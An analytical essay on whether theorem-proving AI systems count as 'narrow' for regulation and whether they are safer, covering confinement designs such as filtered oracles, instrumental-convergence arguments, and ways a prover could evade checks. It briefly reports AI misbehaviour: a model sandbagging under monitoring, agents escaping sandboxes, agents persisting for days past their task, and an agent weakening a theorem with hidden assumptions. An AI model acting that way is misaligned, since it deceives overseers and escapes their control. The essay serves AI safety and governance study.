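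*Levels of AGI*, a framework Google DeepMind presented in 2023, distinguishes a system's performance from its generality. As quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), it defines performance as the depth of a system's capabilities, or how the system compares with people on a given task, and generality as their breadth, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target standard. Under these definitions, a chess program that beats every human can still be narrow.

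The framework, as quoted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), defines a narrow system as one that handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The 2024 paper adds a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle complex tasks across several fields. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also divides generality more finely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as a choice between two categories.

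Other writers care more about how a system operates. Anthony Aguirre, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, is most worried about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three worries him less, even if it is very strong in the other two. Eric Drexler, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources.

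Treaty drafters need a definition that countries can enforce against each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that could lead to more capable general models, but allow safe narrow models and specific applications such as self-driving cars.

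### Six tests

These sources suggest six tests. Each needs a cutoff before anyone can apply it to a prover, and some of the cutoffs here are arbitrary.

1. **Training.** A system is narrow if its developers trained the model that directs the work mainly to produce proofs.
2. **Range of tasks.** It is narrow if that model, taken out of its harness, can't do ordinary work outside proof, such as summarizing a contract or building a website.
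3. **Actions and tools.** It is narrow if it can take only a short, fixed list of actions, none of which is meant to affect anything outside the proof environment.
4. **Time unattended.** It is narrow if it must stop or report to a person within about an hour.
5. **Output.** It is narrow if it returns only formal code that a fixed program can accept or reject.
6. **Permitted use.** It is narrow if the developer restricts it to certain users or certain kinds of work.

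The range test has to apply to the model rather than the finished product. Otherwise, a developer could pass it by removing tools, a change the actions test already covers. Similarly, EU rules for a general-purpose model still apply after a company builds the model into a larger system.

The actions test draws on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who rate agents partly by how much they can change their environment and how much that environment matters to people. They point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and environment. Their scale distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and those where an agent can affect the outside world only through people. None of these categories covers an agent that breaks into a company's servers, because it acts on real systems without moving physical objects or going through people. For provers, it is more useful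 to ask whether an action can affect anything outside the proof environment.

Running time is a crude measure of independence, since a slow search can spend days on a problem that a good student solves in an hour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of an agent's goals from how long the same work would take people. That would be a better test, but developers usually publish running times, and nobody has measured how long people would need for most of these proofs.

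### The six systems compared

The table applies the tests to six systems. "Mixed" means that the answer depends on which part of the system is tested or how the system is used.

| System | Training | Range of tasks | Actions and tools | Time unattended | Output | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Narrow: code and mathematics, then Lean proofs | Narrow: proves or disproves Lean statements | Narrow: one Lean tactic at a time | Broad: two to three days per olympiad problem | Narrow: Lean tactics | Narrow: DeepMind's mathematics research |
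| Aristotle | Mixed: search model trained for Lean, plans from a language model | Mixed: proofs about mathematics and software, conversation about them | Narrow: Lean search, planning, geometry solver | Broad: over 40 hours on one paper | Mixed: Lean code and conversation | Broad: public service |
| Nexus agent A | Broad: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Broad: a general model | Narrow: edits to marked parts of a Lean file | Broad: up to 48 hours | Narrow: a Lean file | Narrow: DeepMind's mathematics research |
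| Nexus agent D | Broad: Gemini 3.1 Pro, with AlphaProof as a tool | Broad: a general model | Narrow: the same edits, plus calls to AlphaProof | Broad: hours or days | Narrow: a Lean file | Narrow: DeepMind's mathematics research |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Broad: Claude Opus 4.5, with no added training | Broad: also writes ordinary software | Broad: files, commands, outside models | Broad: 34 hours on one Putnam problem | Broad: Lean code, plans, revised statements | Broad: publicly released code |
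| Fermat run | Broad: a general-purpose research model | Broad: roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Broad: runs code, uses a network and team chat | Broad: 11 days, with occasional human messages | Broad: Lean code, reviews, chat messages | Narrow: model not released |

Several entries are based on what developers have published. For instance, the Aristotle row describes the tools in Harmonic's account of its olympiad system, and the current service may have other tools.

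### Where the tests disagree

Only Numina-Lean-Agent gets the same result on every criterion. Liu and colleagues present its breadth as an advantage, writing that it is "not restricted to theorem proving alone".

Agent A is narrow on three tests and broad on the other three. Its model, Gemini, can write an essay or a web server, but within agent A it can only edit a proof file. Agent A therefore resembles AlphaProof in its interface and Claude Code in its underlying model. AlphaProof's limits come from its weights and would remain if it had more tools, whereas agent A's limits come from software that a developer could rewrite.

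Aristotle is harder to classify because it combines a trained search model with ordinary-language planning and conversation, and people use it on software as well as mathematics. The middle category in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* fits it better than "narrow" or "general", at least if mathematics and software count as separate fields.

A system limited to mathematics can still work on many kinds of problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues used agent D on problems in optimization, graph theory, algebraic geometry and quantum optics. It solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of which had been well known for about 15 years. It also proved a computer-generated conjecture about graphs from 1996. *Levels of AGI* allows a narrow system to handle a clearly scoped set of tasks, but doesn't settle whether all of mathematics is such a set.

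The time test doesn't separate these systems. Even AlphaProof, which is narrow in every other way, ran for days. A time limit on each step wouldn't help much, because software can join short steps into a long run. Each Nexus episode was a bounded session, but agent D could use up to 3,000 episodes on one problem. A system built from Drexler's bounded services could also work on a large project for months, so the limits would have to apply to the whole project rather than to each service.

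The training and range criteria give the same answer for all six systems, but they can conflict. Mistral AI trained Leanstral for work in Lean, yet its instructions invite users to give it any coding task. The action and output criteria also conflict in some harnesses. In FrontierMath Erdős, for example, a model has a full shell but can submit only Lean code.

The permitted-use test gives the oddest results. It classifies the Fermat run as narrow simply because Anthropic hasn't released the model. Similarly, Article 3(63) of the EU law excludes from its definition models that developers use for research before placing them on the market, which seems to cover the Fermat model. But the European Commission also counts a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others. An unreleased model used to prove theorems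 could therefore come under the definition once the company starts using it to maintain its products.

The treaty proposal aims to stop general systems, but it could regulate a narrow prover more strictly than a general model in a proving harness. It would preserve access to existing AI, so people could presumably continue to run agent A with an existing version of Gemini. Training a new AlphaProof, however, would require approval and monitoring, since the first phase alone exceeds 10²² FLOP. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days. If each chip performed 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that would add about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the total to nearly 10²⁴, close to the level the treaty would ban. Much of that computing went into searching for proofs, so the total would depend on what the treaty counted as training.

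Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, since controlling the use of existing models would require more invasive measures. This makes sense for their purpose, but it means the treaty's thresholds don't measure narrowness.

### What a regulator could verify

Training compute is the easiest of these facts to check. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is currently the best metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks. Developers can estimate it before a large run begins. Outsiders can check the estimate to some extent, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

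Scher and colleagues propose having inspectors track those chips and banning any set of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about a year to repeat AlphaProof's first phase of training. A small group could therefore build a modest prover without inspectors noticing, but it couldn't quickly train a frontier model.

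However, the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show what the training was for. To learn that, a regulator would have to examine the data and the rewards. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and, with some exceptions for open-source models, to document the training process for regulators. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a developer who claims that its model is narrow is also claiming that it doesn't have to produce documents that would help test the claim.

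The range test comes closest to the legal definition, and a regulator with direct access to a model could run it. A supposed theorem prover that writes a good legal brief is not narrow. Failure is less informative, because the prompt may have been poor or the model may have held back. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. There is also no standard set of tasks for measuring breadth. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing benchmarks don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The European Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks to identify general-purpose models.

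An inspector can learn about tools and running time from the harness's code, the container's settings and the logs. That evidence can be very good, but it applies only to the version the inspector saw. A developer could add a shell to agent A in an afternoon without retraining Gemini. The settings can also differ from what happens in practice, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped sandboxes meant to isolate them.

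Output is simple to monitor when a system can return only one file. But Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof, so a file can pass comparator and still contain pages of unrelated English text. A regulator who wanted the output to contain only a proof would have to strip the comments and restrict lemma names.

A system can be narrow because its terms permit only certain uses. The terms take minutes to read, but enforcing them requires knowing what customers do with the system. Free licenses make this kind of narrowness almost impossible. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a license generally has to allow use for any purpose, apart from reasonable safety restrictions. Leanstral's Apache license also lets anyone retrain the model for other work, so Leanstral can be narrow only in what it can do.

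### Relabeling a general system

Permitted use is the easiest criterion for a developer to change, since it only requires renaming a general assistant "theorem prover" and limiting the terms of service to mathematics. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model accounts for this by applying "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

The guidelines apply a similar rule to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a stricter category that normally begins at 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can try to show that its model doesn't belong in this category, but it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. Edit markers and a validator like those DeepMind put around Gemini therefore wouldn't exempt a model, though they would still count toward the provider's separate duty to reduce the risk.

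Retraining a model doesn't necessarily make it a new model in law. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the first large training run as part of that model's lifecycle. By this reasoning, ByteDance's natural-language prover would still count as Doubao-Seed-1.6, the general model it is based on.

A different rule applies to outside companies. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Harmonic built Aristotle's search model from another company's language model, it could have specialized that model considerably without exceeding this threshold.

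Definitions based on a system's parts are easier to get around. Under such a definition, one specially trained component makes a system a specialized prover, so agent D qualifies because it calls AlphaProof and agent A doesn't, although the same general model directs both. A company could get a coding assistant classified as a specialized prover by adding a small model trained to fill in lemmas. The training test used here avoids this problem because it applies to the model that directs the work, but it would give developers an incentive to argue about which model that is.

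Names are even less useful to a regulator. Ju and colleagues present Rethlas, an agent that looks for proofs in ordinary language, as imitating the way mathematicians work. It has written instructions for tasks such as constructing counterexamples, and a search engine that covers about 13.6 million mathematical statements. It is built on OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. Ju and colleagues say so, but someone who knew only the name and the task could easily take Rethlas for a system trained for mathematics.

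A treaty exemption for narrow AI would give developers a strong reason to present general systems as narrow. Such a claim would be plausible in mathematics, because general models are now among the best theorem provers. A laboratory could train a general reasoning model on a lot of Lean code, describe the project as a prover, and cite real theorems as evidence. The compute limits proposed by Scher and colleagues would help, since they don't depend on what a developer calls the run. Under the same proposal, inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods.

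Fixed compute limits become less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 would need about 4 × 10²² in 2028, which is below the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each lower limit would cover more systems like AlphaProof.

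### What the label still separates

The best argument for keeping the word "narrow" is that some trained provers can't do other work. AlphaProof's network has no training in following requests, so nobody can ask it to send an email, and AlphaGeometry is limited to geometry. These systems differ from Claude Code in what they can do, not only in what their developers allow.

The European Commission's list of models that aren't general-purpose supports this use of the label. It includes hypothetical models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or predict the weather. Training a model with a lot of compute therefore doesn't make it general if it learns to do only one task.

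A Lean prover is harder to classify as narrow than a chess program, because a proof is text and Lean is a programming language. AlphaProof's network was also first trained on ordinary code and mathematical writing, so it may have kept some ability to continue a program. DeepMind's published results are all about proofs, and testing AlphaProof on ordinary programming tasks would be more convincing than reasoning from its design. The same test would be even more useful for provers that began as general language models. Reinforcement learning on proofs may weaken a model's other abilities, but there is no reason to assume that it removes them. Aristotle's search model, for example, still reasons in ordinary language.

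The label "narrow" is therefore most defensible for a small model that fails when tested on other work. Agent A doesn't meet that standard. "A general model with a narrow interface" is a longer description, but from it a regulator can learn that the limits are in the software around the model, which is the part to inspect after every update.

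## Is a theorem prover still a safer kind of system?

The case for treating theorem provers as safer than other AI systems is mostly about their output. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A prover can affect the world only through the proofs it produces.
2. A small trusted program decides whether to accept each proof.
3. Deceiving people, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would not help a prover produce a proof that passes.
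4. A prover therefore has no reason to do any of these things.

The conclusion also assumes that a prover does only what helps it produce proofs. If these assumptions all hold, people can use a prover without trusting it, just as they can accept a Lean proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

### Oracles and checked proofs

The argument comes from earlier proposals for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable challenges even with this limited design. One problem is that a capable enough oracle could use its answers to persuade or mislead its operators, who may not be able to tell a good answer from a manipulative one.

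Proofs are unusual answers because a simple program can check them. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) uses this fact to design a way to get proofs from an untrusted AI. The AI sends its proof to a filter, which tells the people outside only whether there is a solution. The AI could still send a message by choosing when to answer, so the filter accepts proofs only during a fixed period, for example the first ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends.

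Each AI answers only yes or no, so Christiano recovers the proof through a series of questions. People ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. They then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and work out the rest one digit at a time, with a new AI for each question. They end up with the shortest proof the AIs could find, or the first in dictionary order if there are several. No AI chooses which proof people read, so none can hide a message in its choice of argument or lemma names.

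A bug in the filter could let an AI out. The filter also can't distinguish an AI that fails to find a proof from one that holds it back, so Christiano relies on giving each AI a strong enough incentive to answer. He acknowledges that the method is very inefficient. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, which would be 1.3 billion bits at only 100 bits per line. Finding that length and then each bit would take about 2.6 billion questions, or nearly 50,000 years at ten minutes each.

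Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, explored a similar design in an imaginary conversation. One character proposes a series of safer question-answering systems, and the other finds problems with them, until they arrive at an AI that proves theorems people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs only a 0 or a 1. The skeptic agrees that this might work but considers it useless for protecting the world from other AIs, because most of the work in his field is thinking up theorems, not proving them. If the AI could also suggest theorems, he would worry that it might use them to influence how people design later systems.

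Mathematicians would find such a prover far more useful than Yudkowsky's skeptic does, but many also want help choosing what to prove. Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for the field, so researchers are working toward the ability that worried the skeptic.

### Harmless goals and harmful means

The worry that a prover might seek resources or resist shutdown comes from a more general argument about goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still cause harm. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to take over other machines. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its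 designers explicitly counteract them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, lists theorem provers among the kinds of technology that could face these pressures. But it is describing ways to build a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal, so the remark doesn't show that software that can only write proofs would behave like the chess robot.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. One of his examples, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, is close to a theorem prover. In many situations, it would have a reason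 to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, which might include people.

Giving the AI a modest goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more and more resources to check that there are 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Similarly, the agents in the Hugging Face attack kept going for days after they had the correct flag because they were unsure how the scorer worked. A prover usually has less to be unsure about, because it can check its proof with the same kernel that will be used to judge it.

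Bostrom's argument also requires that the agent have a goal that extends into the future and recognize that an intermediate aim would help. Resources must be worth the effort of acquiring them, which they often aren't for an agent with no easy way to get them.

*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, notes that Bostrom advises humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. The paper examines this view by considering an agent whose goals are completely unknown. Developers know much more about a prover, including what they rewarded and which actions were available to it. This is better evidence than a general claim about all possible agents, though it doesn't tell them exactly what the prover learned to pursue.

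### Acting only through proofs

AlphaProof nearly satisfies the first premise, because it chooses tactics and fixed software does everything else. But it can enter any tactic as text, and Lean code can perform other actions while running, so AlphaProof still needs a secure sandbox.

An agent with a shell and network access can do more than write a proof. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could run programs, call an outside platform and post in a team chat, and the finished proof was only one of the things they produced. Even an agent that submits only a Lean file can affect other systems while writing it, unless something stops it.

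Even a tightly confined prover can influence people with work that Lean hasn't verified. Tsoukalas and colleagues used agent D, the most elaborate agent in AlphaProof Nexus, on questions related to the graph reconstruction conjecture. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. The conjecture is, roughly, that you can work out the structure of any graph with at least three points from all the smaller graphs made by deleting a single point. The agent proved one variant. For a harder statement about an algorithm, it produced only sketches and strategies, but these helped the researchers understand the problem and simplify their conjectures. Christiano's filter would have prevented the researchers from reading this unverified work.

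A correct proof can also be dangerous. If a prover disproves the statement that a program never writes outside its own memory, it has found a possible security flaw. In *The Friendly AI Game*, an online discussion of designs for safe AI, a participant mentions a proposal to ask an AI isolated from the outside world for a fast algorithm for SAT, a family of logic problems. A practical algorithm would break much of the encryption used on the internet. The safety argument is about what a prover might do on its own, so it doesn't cover what people might do with the results.

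### Who chooses the statement

The second premise is well supported for the proof itself. Lean's kernel is small, comparator can check a proof against a trusted statement, and checking with a second kernel makes an undetected bug less likely. But someone or something outside the kernel still has to choose which statement to prove.

If people have fixed the statement, a prover can succeed only by proving it, disproving it or exploiting a flaw in the checker. A prover that writes the statement itself can also succeed by choosing an easier one. A person or model then has to decide whether the statement is acceptable, and misleading them could help the prover succeed.

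Claude Code's work on the plasma theorem shows how this could happen without any intention to deceive. Each lemma it added as an assumption made the project look closer to completion while weakening the theorem. A human supervisor noticed the problem, but many projects leave such reviews to language models, and the agent's comments in the code could bias those models.

The size of this problem depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem has a short Lean statement, so the agents had little opportunity to mislead anyone about what they had proved. A theorem that depends on hundreds of new definitions offers many more opportunities, even if the kernel checks its proof just as strictly.

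### What would help and what training rewards

The third premise is false as stated, because more resources often help a prover. AlphaProof solved about twice as many Putnam problems with its largest budget as with its smallest, and both of GPT-6 Astra's disproofs of Erdős problem 1 cost more than the benchmark's limit. Any prover about to run out of time would benefit from avoiding shutdown, and an agent that can talk to people might persuade them to extend its budget.

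A prover won't necessarily try to do these things. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives Omohundro's shortest version of the argument: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you're off, you should try to stay on. The same reasoning seems to apply to proving theorems, but it assumes an agent that has a goal, understands that it could be switched off, and can do something about it. A trained prover may have none of these features.

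When AlphaProof failed to prove a statement during training, the scheduler gave it a larger search budget for the next attempt. A system could therefore have gained computing time by failing on purpose. But the network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, so training never rewarded deliberate failure. The network also saw only the current Lean goals and had no information about the scheduler.

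*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, makes a more general version of this argument. A chess program searches through moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search space. Extra computing power can help it find a better move, but can't lead it to consider stealing a computer. The post says that such behavior is impossible by definition, which is too strong a claim about real software because the designers may not realize everything their program can do. For example, AlphaProof's designers wanted it to search for proofs, but the tactics it can write are also code.

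According to the post, Omohundro's concerns do apply if the designers give the program a wider range of actions. In its example, an armed military drone taught to play chess might try to win by killing its opponent. A coding agent is more like the drone than the chess program, because it can run any command its environment permits.

Seed-Prover 1.5 is an intermediate case. It decides when to search Mathlib or run Python, and it is rewarded for a complete proof. It was limited to 28 tool calls. More would sometimes have helped, but as far as its developers describe, none of the tools could raise the limit, so training could not reward the model for raising it. If a Python script had been able to change the limit, an attempt that did so by accident might have succeeded, and the reward would have made the model more likely to do it again. A prover can learn to exploit a bug in Lean in the same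 way.

General models are harder to assess because they learn from many kinds of tasks. A model that learns to work around obstacles in ordinary programming may do the same during a proof, even if nobody rewarded it for that in Lean. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture escaped its sandbox during unrelated work. This shows that a system skilled at mathematics may also bypass restrictions, but not that it would do so while proving theorems.

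A system can also do harmful things that wouldn't help it, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did because they misunderstood the scorer. So even if developers could show that bad behavior would never help a prover, they would still need to know whether the prover believed it would.

General models may have behaved this way in these incidents because they have learned to persist and to treat restrictions as obstacles. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they have a lasting drive to survive or gain resources, which the incidents don't establish. The learned habit is enough to cause trouble during a long proof run, especially if the theorem is too hard for the model.

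### The case for small trained provers

The safety argument is still fairly convincing for a small prover such as AlphaProof, because it is limited mainly by what it has learned and only partly by its sandbox. Connecting it to a web browser wouldn't enable it to plan a cyberattack. Responsible Intelligent Systems comes closest to defending this position, although the post is about chess programs and doesn't mention provers trained on text.

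The main objection is that small provers may be too weak to replace general models. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine Erdős statements that the basic Gemini agent proved, even when AlphaProof had more computing time than it used as a tool. If people still need Gemini to find the main idea, using AlphaProof to fill in the details removes little of the risk.

This objection is less serious for routine work. Someone who already has a detailed proof may need only a tool to complete small steps, and a prover that sometimes fails can be good enough for that. Isabelle's `sledgehammer` can complete such steps without a language model.

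But making a small prover more powerful may also make it less narrow. Aristotle uses a far larger model than AlphaProof, reasons in ordinary language and can discuss its work with users. These features help it solve problems and make it more useful, but they also weaken the case that it is safe. A much stronger prover that is as narrow as AlphaProof might be possible, but nobody has demonstrated one on research problems.

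### The case that the category has dissolved

A second position is that "theorem prover" no longer describes a separate kind of system, because the strongest provers are general models. Some of the best evidence for this view is the shift that Tsoukalas and colleagues report from specialized systems to simple loops around language models. Their claim is about performance and cost, though, and they draw no conclusion about safety.

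A system's success in mathematics is no evidence that it is safe if it can also write malicious software or manipulate people. Astra is the clearest example, since it leads on open Erdős problems and also has OpenAI's highest rating for cybersecurity risk. A rule that restricted advanced AI but exempted systems that prove theorems would exempt Astra.

This is a strong argument against relying on the label, but it doesn't show that safe provers no longer exist. AlphaProof didn't gain new abilities when Gemini became better at Lean, just as a dedicated chess program doesn't become more dangerous when a general model learns to play chess well.

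The performance evidence is also more mixed than the word "dissolved" suggests. AxiomProver narrowly led a system built on general models on Lean Eval in November, and Aleph matched the best general models on ProofBench. These results do little to support the safety argument, because Axiom hasn't disclosed which models it uses, and a system with specialized training can still rely on a general model. The argument still lacks an example of a prover that competes with the best general models but fails at tasks outside mathematics.

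### The case for judging the deployment

A third position is that safety depends on how people deploy a model rather than on how it was trained. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini can edit only marked parts of a Lean file, and a validator rejects changes to the theorem. Leanstral has specialized training, but a user can give it access to a whole project and automatically approve everything it does. Gemini is then the more confined model, even though it is the general one.

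A comment in *The Friendly AI Game* contains an early version of this idea. The commenter imagines an AI that lives in a simulated universe and knows nothing about the real one. Such an AI could be very good at proving theorems, but it couldn't give advice on making money or translate an English book into natural Finnish. The commenter calls it narrow because it lacks information, and says it could be a broad AI if people gave it more.

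A confined language model such as Gemini differs somewhat from the AI in the comment because it learned a great deal about the world during training, including human psychology, computer security and perhaps the weaknesses of Lean. Edit markers limit what Gemini can change, but neither they nor a container can remove that information. If the container has a flaw, the information could make an escape easier. AlphaProof is closer to the AI in the comment because its training data contained much less about the outside world.

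Confinement also covers only one use of a model. While Gemini is editing a proof file in one container, other people can use the same model for unrelated work. The developers can remove the restrictions, and anyone who stole the weights could ignore them. A much more capable general model built to prove theorems would also be much more capable at other tasks.

This objection matters more for some decisions than for others. A mathematician leaving an agent running overnight should care mainly about its permissions, network connection and whether anyone will notice if something goes wrong. A general model in a secure container may well be safer there than a trained prover with access to the mathematician's files. A government deciding whether a company should train a new model has to consider what people could do with the model outside the container.

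Confinement also has drawbacks. The agents in the Fermat run coordinated through a team chat and an outside platform, and Gemini had neither kind of tool in AlphaProof Nexus. Developers who want to formalize large theories will therefore be tempted to give their agents more access. Sometimes they can provide the same benefit without more access. For example, FrontierMath Erdős puts its library of papers inside the container, so a model can consult the literature without an internet connection.
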